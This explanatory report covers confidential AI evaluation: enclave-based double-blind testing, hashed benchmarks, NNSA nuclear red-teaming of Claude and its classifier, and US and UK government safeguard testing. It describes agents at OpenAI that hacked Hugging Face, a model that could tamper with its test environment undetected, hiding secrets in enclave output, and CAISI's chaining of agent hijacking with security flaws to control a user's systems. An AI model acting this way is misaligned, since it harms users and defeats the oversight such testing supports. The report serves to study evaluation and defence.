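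The approved code needs careful review because an enclave releases whatever the code is written to output. Even without network access, blacked-out code could still hide a secret in the results. If the only output is a list of 1,000 right-or-wrong marks, it can hold 125 bytes of information, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a question of about 20 words. A strict limit on output size therefore protects the developer better than the evaluator. The evaluator is safer if only it receives the detailed results, especially the model's answers, which often reveal the question.

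Attestation also does not show that the tested model is the one customers use. An enclave can confirm that the weights match a certain hash, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer's claim that the public product uses them too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, and think cryptography may eventually prove that the tested and public versions match. Such a proof would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, because they affect what users can get from it.

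The results may be hazardous. If a model gives dangerous help, its answers leave the enclave for the evaluator's computers, where the usual rules on storage and deletion apply. The developer also cannot see the evaluator's questions. A dishonest evaluator could request weapons instructions while claiming to test the model, and the developer's monitoring would not catch it. The developer can cap the number of questions and vet the evaluator beforehand, but these are the ordinary protections that enclaves were supposed to supplement.

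### The 2024 pilot with a stand-in model

OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI tried the method in 2024 with material that was not secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of UK AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used to run AI models.

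The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to put together, approve and run the test. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. They spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants said they wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets users see that a connection is secure without the technical details.

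The pilot left two security problems unsolved. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model. Larger tests would also need many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model's design. Researchers had already found ways to attack earlier enclaves by observing such indirect signals or by causing hardware faults.

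### The double-blind tests of Gemini in 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such tests with a real secret on each side. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI chose only prompts that no model had ever processed, covering hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

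The enclave ran on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI's staff held the keys to the prompts and answers, and graded the answers themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers.

Trask and colleagues say the method slows computing by less than 5%, but they take this figure from NVIDIA's 2023 work on the H100 and did not measure it in the Gemini tests. As in 2024, they identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They don't publish how much money or staff time these took, which an evaluator would need to know to decide whether it has the resources to use the method.

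The tests also fell short of the design. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's code using only public software components during the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it all against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not independently reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, although its source code was open. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports.

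This last limitation matters because Google owned the model as well as the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves relies on the cloud company being a separate party with little reason to cheat, but here AVERI was hiding its questions from the company that owned the cloud. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud. The technical evidence supports the claim that the enclave makes prompts much less likely to leak into training data by accident. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), goes further and states without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. An evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would want an independent cloud and an independent verifier.

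MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment and that nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method works, but not how safe the model is. Double-blind testing can protect a score from contamination, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model credits from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

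Flash-Lite was also an undemanding test case. Google had released it to the public more than a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to run tests across many connected machines.

### Access to model internals and CAISI's agreement

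The Gemini tests covered only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that would also give evaluators limited access to a model's internals, which is part of the deepest access level (AL3). An evaluator could record the model's internal activity, alter it to see how the answers change, or trace which parts of the model handle a prompt. Controls on the enclave's output would limit what the evaluator could take out.

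Pour Demain tried this with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave slowed this work by about 33%, compared with about 7% when GLM-5.1 only answered questions. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they explain in detail why the two figures differ.

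Normally, the main processor records the sequence of operations needed to produce a piece of text, and the AI chip replays it with a single instruction. UK AISI's tool for looking inside the model has to copy data out at each layer, so it turns this shortcut off. The processor then sends the chip hundreds of separate instructions, and in an enclave, encrypting each exchange takes extra time. A test with the shortcut off but without the tool was also about 33% slower in an enclave, which suggests that the extra exchanges cause most of the slowdown.

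These percentages exclude the slowdown from turning off the shortcut. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a task took 0.445 seconds with no enclave and no inspection, and 2.168 seconds with both, almost five times as long. An evaluator could probably tolerate this delay for a few hundred prompts. The tool could also be redesigned to use the shortcut for the layers the evaluator is not inspecting.

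The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which produces 6,000 numbers for every word fragment it processes. A full recording of a 1,000-fragment answer would contain 480 million numbers, from which an analyst could learn a good deal about the model's design. The output controls need to protect the developer's secrets without removing the evidence the evaluator needs. Starting with an open model was sensible, but it could not show how much data a developer with secret weights would agree to release.

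The American government is also interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced a research agreement under which CAISI and OpenMined will study ways to test AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. The findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, and it does not commit CAISI to using enclaves for tests of dangerous capabilities.

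### Publishing answers only as codes

Before the enclave pilots, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to publish a sensitive benchmark without its answers. Experts write questions and convert each answer into a hash, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree, and so can check the benchmark's quality without reading any answers. Anyone can then put the published questions to a model, hash its replies and compare the hashes with the published ones.

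The method works only for questions with one exact answer, because two spellings of the same chemical name have unrelated hashes. The answer also has to be obscure. An attacker cannot reverse a hash but can hash guesses until one matches. If a question has 10,000 plausible answers and each guess takes one second, the attacker can try them all in about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

Bricman recommends a deliberately slow type of hash and describes settings under which each guess takes one processor core about a minute. The same search would then take almost seven days on one core. But an attacker with 100 cores could finish in 100 minutes, and so could an attacker with one core whose language model ranked the right answer among its 100 best guesses. Slowing the hash further would also slow down honest users. At a minute per answer, a developer with one core already needs more than eight hours to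 mark 500 questions.

Bricman also combines each answer with its question before hashing, so an attacker can't reuse one list of hashes for every question. Cracking a large benchmark in full therefore takes a lot of computation, but an attacker may want only one answer. Bricman acknowledges that he aims to make the search unattractive rather than impossible. Language models have become much better at listing likely answers since 2023, so the protection is weaker now than when he proposed it.

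Hiding the answers does not help if the questions are hazardous. Someone who reads a question about which additive solves a certain production problem learns that the problem exists and that an additive can solve it. A set of such questions could serve as an outline of the subject. Publishing them with conspicuously hidden answers could also attract people who enjoy breaking codes.

One remedy is to mix the dangerous questions with many harmless ones. But if only 10 of 100 questions are dangerous, a model that answers only those ten correctly scores 10%, far below the 90% of a model that misses only those ten. Bricman considers such extreme results unlikely, but even in milder cases the overall score would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

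Hashing also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score, and it gives the developer every question in advance. An enclave handles both problems better because it keeps the questions hidden and can send the results directly to the evaluator. Hashed benchmarks are still useful for developers who want to check their own models on subjects where the questions are safe to publish.

### Which kinds of red-teaming fit

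Enclaves suit tests whose questions and procedure are fixed before the run. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score answers without direct human judgement. Both sides can approve the test code once and then reuse it on later models. AVERI's marking shows that people can also judge the answers, provided they do so after the run.

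Other kinds of work fit less well:

| Type of work | Fit with an enclave | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, marked by software | Good | Both sides approve the code once, and the questions are the main secret |
| Fixed questions, marked by experts | Good | The answers can go to the evaluator alone |
| Recording internals on fixed prompts | Possible | The output is large and may reveal the model's design |
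| Simulated cyberattacks | Poor for now | The model needs tools and a whole practice network |
| Uplift studies with novices | Poor | Many people use the model for days or weeks, and hiding the tasks from the developer is rarely the main concern |
| Open-ended probing by experts | Poor | Each step depends on the last answer |

For cyber tests, Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt at once if a model tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. Their account of attestation gives reason to doubt this, because the system hashes software as it loads, and they warn elsewhere that an administrator who can get into the enclave could change the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash. A model that found a similar weakness during a test might also go undetected. After the escapes of 2026, evaluators would still need network isolation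 and live monitoring.

Expert probing is hard to fit into this kind of testing because its value lies in improvisation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators can think of new ways to probe a system, and quotes the researcher Alex Mallen on how hard it is to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings it used. A specialist who gets a strange answer will want to follow it up, perhaps with a new tool or a different version of the model. If each change to the test code needed 27 minutes of joint review, as in the 2024 pilot, reviewing 20 changes would take nine hours.

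The two sides could technically avoid this by approving a simple chat program once and letting the expert type anything into it, which would hide the expert's prompts. But few developers are likely to allow weeks of unmonitored access, possibly to a model with reduced safeguards. Contracts, vetting and session logs still make more sense for this work, even though they expose the expert's methods.

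Some outside work depends on reading the developer's own records. In August 2026, for example, METR published an investigation into AI agents at OpenAI that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. MINT Research reports that three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. Such investigators cannot know in advance which records they will need or what they will conclude.

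An evaluator can combine the two approaches by running one set of questions in an enclave and an equally difficult set through the developer's ordinary service. If a later model scored 85% on the set exposed to the developer and 60% on the set hidden in the enclave, the gap would be evidence that the exposed questions had leaked into training. Experts could then concentrate on probing the areas where the hidden score was high. When the questions draw on classified knowledge, governments may not accept an enclave in a commercial data centre, and the alternative is to bring the model into a classified computer system.

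## Nuclear red-teaming inside classified systems

Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject for outside testing. For biology tests, a developer can hire virologists to write a marking scheme and then keep it. The people who know most about nuclear weapons work for governments, and they are not allowed to tell a company which of its model's answers are dangerous because that knowledge is classified. The best-documented attempt to work within this limit is Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

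### Why experts cannot share their marks

An expert can reveal a secret just by marking an answer. Suppose a model gives eight values for some quantity in a weapon's design, and an expert marks one of them as dangerous. Anyone who reads the marks can infer the correct value. An overall score is safer to share because it covers many answers, but the developer can't use it to identify which answers were dangerous.

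Secrecy also makes the tests harder to plan. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) draws on the forum's 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts. It explains that without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, companies struggle to work out how harm could happen, design tests for it or decide which results should worry them. The workshops therefore concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities, which people can discuss without knowing how to design a weapon. Even on those subjects, much of the important information is sensitive or classified.

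### Claude in a top secret environment

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that nobody had put a frontier model in a top secret environment before. A later Anthropic document dates the formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, so they probably signed an agreement about two months before testing began.

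The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Findings from the last months of the pilot could therefore improve later safeguards but came too late to affect the decision to release that model.

Anthropic states in its model report on Claude Opus 4 that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and that the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic does not publish the results. The report has more than ten pages on biological risk, with scores and thresholds, but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk.

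Anthropic's position resembles Google DeepMind's in the double-blind tests, where AVERI kept the prompts and answers to itself. But AVERI could have told Google DeepMind more, whereas NNSA staff need the government's permission to release classified details. Anthropic had told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. If it received only broad metrics and guidance, it had little detail to share.

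### Turning secret findings into a filter

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier for nuclear conversations, which they announced in August 2025. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that separate possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. An indicator can describe a worrying line of questioning without including the answers, so Anthropic could look for people seeking secret information without learning that information.

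Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts generated from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts and that Anthropic avoided real conversations to protect its users' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

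| Step | What crossed the classification boundary | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA staff test Claude | The model went in, and broad metrics and guidance came out | Detailed results and the classified knowledge used to judge them |
| The NNSA writes the indicators | A list that Anthropic's staff could read | The classified knowledge behind the list |
| Anthropic builds and tests the classifier | The NNSA's example prompts came out, and Anthropic's test results went in | Users' real conversations |
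| The NNSA checks the results | Confirmation of the labels, and feedback | Any classified reasons for the feedback |
| Anthropic runs the classifier on Claude | Nothing needed to cross | Users' conversations, which stayed with Anthropic |

The arrangement protects both sides' secrets but leaves each with incomplete knowledge. The NNSA's experts know what is dangerous but did not use real conversations to check the classifier. Anthropic can read the conversations the classifier flags but must judge them without the classified knowledge. If a user approached a weapons problem in a way the indicators did not cover, both could miss it.

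### What 300 prompts can establish

In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is the source of the widely reported 96% accuracy. These figures measure how well the classifier recognises worrying conversations, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, which the secret red-teaming examined.

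There were no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. For a set of just over 300 prompts, the percentages fit about 231 harmful prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 benign ones.

Eighty-five benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 85 prompts, the limit is about 3.5%, or one false alarm in every 28 benign conversations.

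A rate that high would matter because dangerous nuclear conversations are rare. If there were a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones, a classifier with a 3.5% false-alarm rate would flag 35,000 of the harmless ones and about 95 of the harmful ones, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show at the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

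The detection rate is uncertain too. The classifier detected 219 of 231 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. An attacker can reword a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of going unnoticed, there would be about a 66% chance of at least one of 20 attempts getting through, although the classifier would probably have flagged the user many times by then.

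All these limits hold only if the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations. Anthropic found that real use was "more complex and surprising", and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier's false-alarm rate in use was therefore above zero, which the small test had not ruled out. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused the old ones, the published accuracy is probably too high.

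The best evidence from actual use came from Anthropic's own red-teamers. They sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This was a fair test because they had no chance to adapt to the classifier, but Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed. At the time, the classifier ran on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share had been 20%, a classifier that detected 94.8% of the harmful conversations it checked would have caught about 19% of all harmful conversations on Claude.

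### Objections to the project

One objection is that chatbots add little to the nuclear threat because would-be bomb makers mainly lack material. The Frontier Model Forum calls access to high-quality nuclear material the principal bottleneck and suggests that testing the defences of nuclear facilities may be more useful than testing AI models. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna research centre that held the workshops with the forum, takes the danger from models more seriously, suggesting that a model could be valuable to people trying to build a weapon of mass destruction and choose a target for it.

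The objection is strongest for terrorists, who have no easy way to get the material. A government that already has the material could save time with good advice on design, but it would have its own scientists and could run a freely available model that Anthropic's classifier does not monitor. The classifier therefore seems most useful against people with some expertise but no state laboratory, who would still need the material.

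Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. This is a good reason to run the tests, since even a small chance of helping someone build a nuclear weapon deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the tests found a danger. Anthropic adds that a classifier also has to protect legitimate users, because an overcautious model might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework.

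Another objection is that the public cannot check the result. Nobody outside the partnership knows what the NNSA asked Claude, what it would have counted as a failure or whether any model failed. The decision to build a classifier doesn't settle the last question, because the two sides may have been responding to a worrying ability found in the red-teaming or taking a precaution. Anthropic replies that the government has expertise that companies lack, and it describes the arrangement as rigorous third-party testing. The NNSA's involvement makes the classifier's results more credible than a company's test of its own product, but the results of the red-teaming are not public.

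Another concern is that private companies could gain access to sensitive nuclear knowledge. Anthropic responds that the NNSA chose what to put in the indicators and wrote them at a level it could share. That should keep out the most dangerous details, but the list still shows which lines of questioning worry the agency. Each additional company that receives the list increases the risk of a leak.

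Anthropic's other work for the Energy Department may give it wider access. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people. Anthropic says in an announcement about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, that Claude can draw on fifty years of the department's research. These projects also make the department a customer of the company whose models the NNSA tests. The department therefore has a practical reason to want the models to be safe, but also a reason to avoid a public dispute with a supplier.

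### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped that other developers would build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The forum's January 2026 paper mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard, along with removing certain information from models, but does not report that any other company had adopted one. It describes substantial uncertainty about which extra measures are necessary and whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should take them.

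A company that copied Anthropic's design would still need the NNSA's help to obtain the indicators and to have people with classified knowledge check that its version worked. The forum wants to reduce this dependence by developing nuclear tests that use no classified information. Such tests would be easier to share but could cover only the parts of the problem that experts can discuss openly.

FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the NNSA has authorised its first organisation-wide cloud system for secret and restricted data, again with Amazon Web Services. Its announced purpose is Genesis Mission research, but it could perhaps also make it easier to test several developers' models, if the agency approved that use and had enough staff. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said the government could no longer keep up with industry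 through procurement cycles of five to seven years. Classified testing has a similar problem, because a developer may replace a model before the agency has finished examining it.

### The partnership during the 2026 dispute

On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. It wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

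The order was broad enough to affect the nuclear red-teaming, although the dispute was not about that work. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the red-teaming would continue.

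Some of Anthropic's other federal work resumed within months. Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, reports that the government reactivated the company's status as a federal contractor on 12 June. The same month, an unnamed official described an exercise in which American intelligence agencies and Anthropic searched highly sensitive government systems for weaknesses with the company's Mythos model. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the model found some within hours, though the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a three-year, $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission and a wider agreement to supply Claude to government bodies, both in October.

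None of these announcements shows whether the NNSA still tests Claude. The exercise with the intelligence agencies used a model to examine the government's computers, whereas the NNSA had examined the model itself. In its 2026 model report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises its findings on chemical, biological and autonomy risks but not on nuclear risk. The tests may have ended or continued in secret, since Anthropic did not publish the results even when it was on good terms with the NNSA.

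If the tests stopped, Anthropic could not easily replace them. The company said in 2025 that it ran no nuclear tests of its own, and a private evaluator cannot lawfully use the classified knowledge the NNSA used. Another government body could take over only if it had suitable experts, and CAISI, which also does classified testing, would probably need the nuclear laboratories' help. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but as models improved and users found new ways to ask questions, nobody at the company could check the indicators against the classified knowledge they came from.

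## Government testing bodies and the control of their results

Most government testing of AI models goes through CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. Both cover several kinds of risk and rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, the best-documented results were private reports that helped companies fix flaws. During 2026, the White House took closer control of what CAISI could publish, how the government reviewed new models and when Britain could test them.

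### Joint safeguard testing in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what both bodies received and what they returned. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions.

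The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it models with reduced safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse, the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations, and prototypes of new safeguards. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week. Whenever OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again.

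UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers. An article from the think tank CEPA later stated that OpenAI had fixed every flaw before releasing GPT-5, but OpenAI claimed less in its own account. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

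The testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack, so the number of flaws they found is a poor measure of the public's exposure. But those advantages made the work faster and uncovered problems that OpenAI could fix before anyone else found them. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic also provided non-public tools and details of its safeguards. Neither company would likely give such material to a tester who could publish it immediately.

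Both companies later published accounts of the work, which shows that findings can be kept confidential at first and published later when a developer can fix the flaw. This is harder with findings about a model's abilities, because the people who need the warning are often outside the company.

### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* puts the total at five developers, counting OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed earlier. CAISI said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

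By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total gives little idea of how thorough the work was, because a short check and a long investigation each count as one evaluation.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies who can give feedback on evaluations. CAISI is part of a civilian standards institute, so it needs other agencies' knowledge of weapons and intelligence threats. But involving those agencies means more officials may see a developer's secrets, and some may work for agencies that would like to use the model.

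| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply reduced-safeguard versions | What each developer must provide, and for how long |
| Other agencies | Their evaluators may take part | Who may see a particular model or its results, and what they may do with them |
| Classified testing | The agreements allow it | Which models have undergone it |
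| Results | The total number of evaluations as of May | Results for the unreleased models |
| Consequences | Findings should lead to voluntary improvements | Any controls the government expects to impose after a bad result |

*US to evaluate upcoming models* also noted that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or any planned controls. A reader can therefore learn that a company cooperates with CAISI, but not whether CAISI has enough access to find a serious problem.

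### The June order and CAISI's public reports

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the announcement of the new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It orders agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

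The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government then helps choose which partners get early access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Under the final text, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

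The classified benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not reach the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The article, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on people familiar with the matter, who said the White House had also ordered CAISI to remove its May announcement and that CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman defended Cairncross's work and said the administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement did not address the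 halt.

The same article describes a struggle within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI had spoken to the administration about preserving CAISI's role. The halt may therefore have been about which office would control testing as well as the danger of publishing results.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 30 June. His letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), supports the NSA's involvement but asks the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd points out that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The same reasoning applies to American models, since a business choosing between two suppliers needs to know the weaknesses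 of both.

### The August framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would learn the details.

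Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, although nobody can withdraw downloaded copies of them if a later test finds a danger.

Companies had commented on a draft, but Axios later reported that they could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting and were essentially relying on memory. The final version had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, even though several had just come to light.

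Companies outside the meeting knew even less. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that they would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place. A company that declined a review could also say nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to reveal that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

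### The refusal to release the framework

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The first response, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly all the useful content blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

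On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November and noted that it came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

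| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber information-sharing law, and privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

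The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption in FOIA covers information that the government has properly classified. In August, however, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that this was no reason to broadcast it to everyone. The government may have classified the document afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons when it published its summary on 6 November.

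The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for the partners' names, which the government took from developers' confidential customer lists. A rival could use the names to find customers, and a thief could use them to find organisations with access to a powerful model. Neither danger is a reason to withhold the general rules for choosing partners.

The list shows that the government sent developers an average of more than two messages a week between 25 June and 17 September. Officials were therefore regularly clearing named organisations to use unreleased models, under rules that the organisations they left out could not read.

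### Testing in America before Britain

In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

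The White House asked for Britain to wait, but UK AISI still received some models before release. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also submitted for American review. It did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved organisations on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only American organisations had access, which is consistent with the White House request but does not show that the request was the reason.

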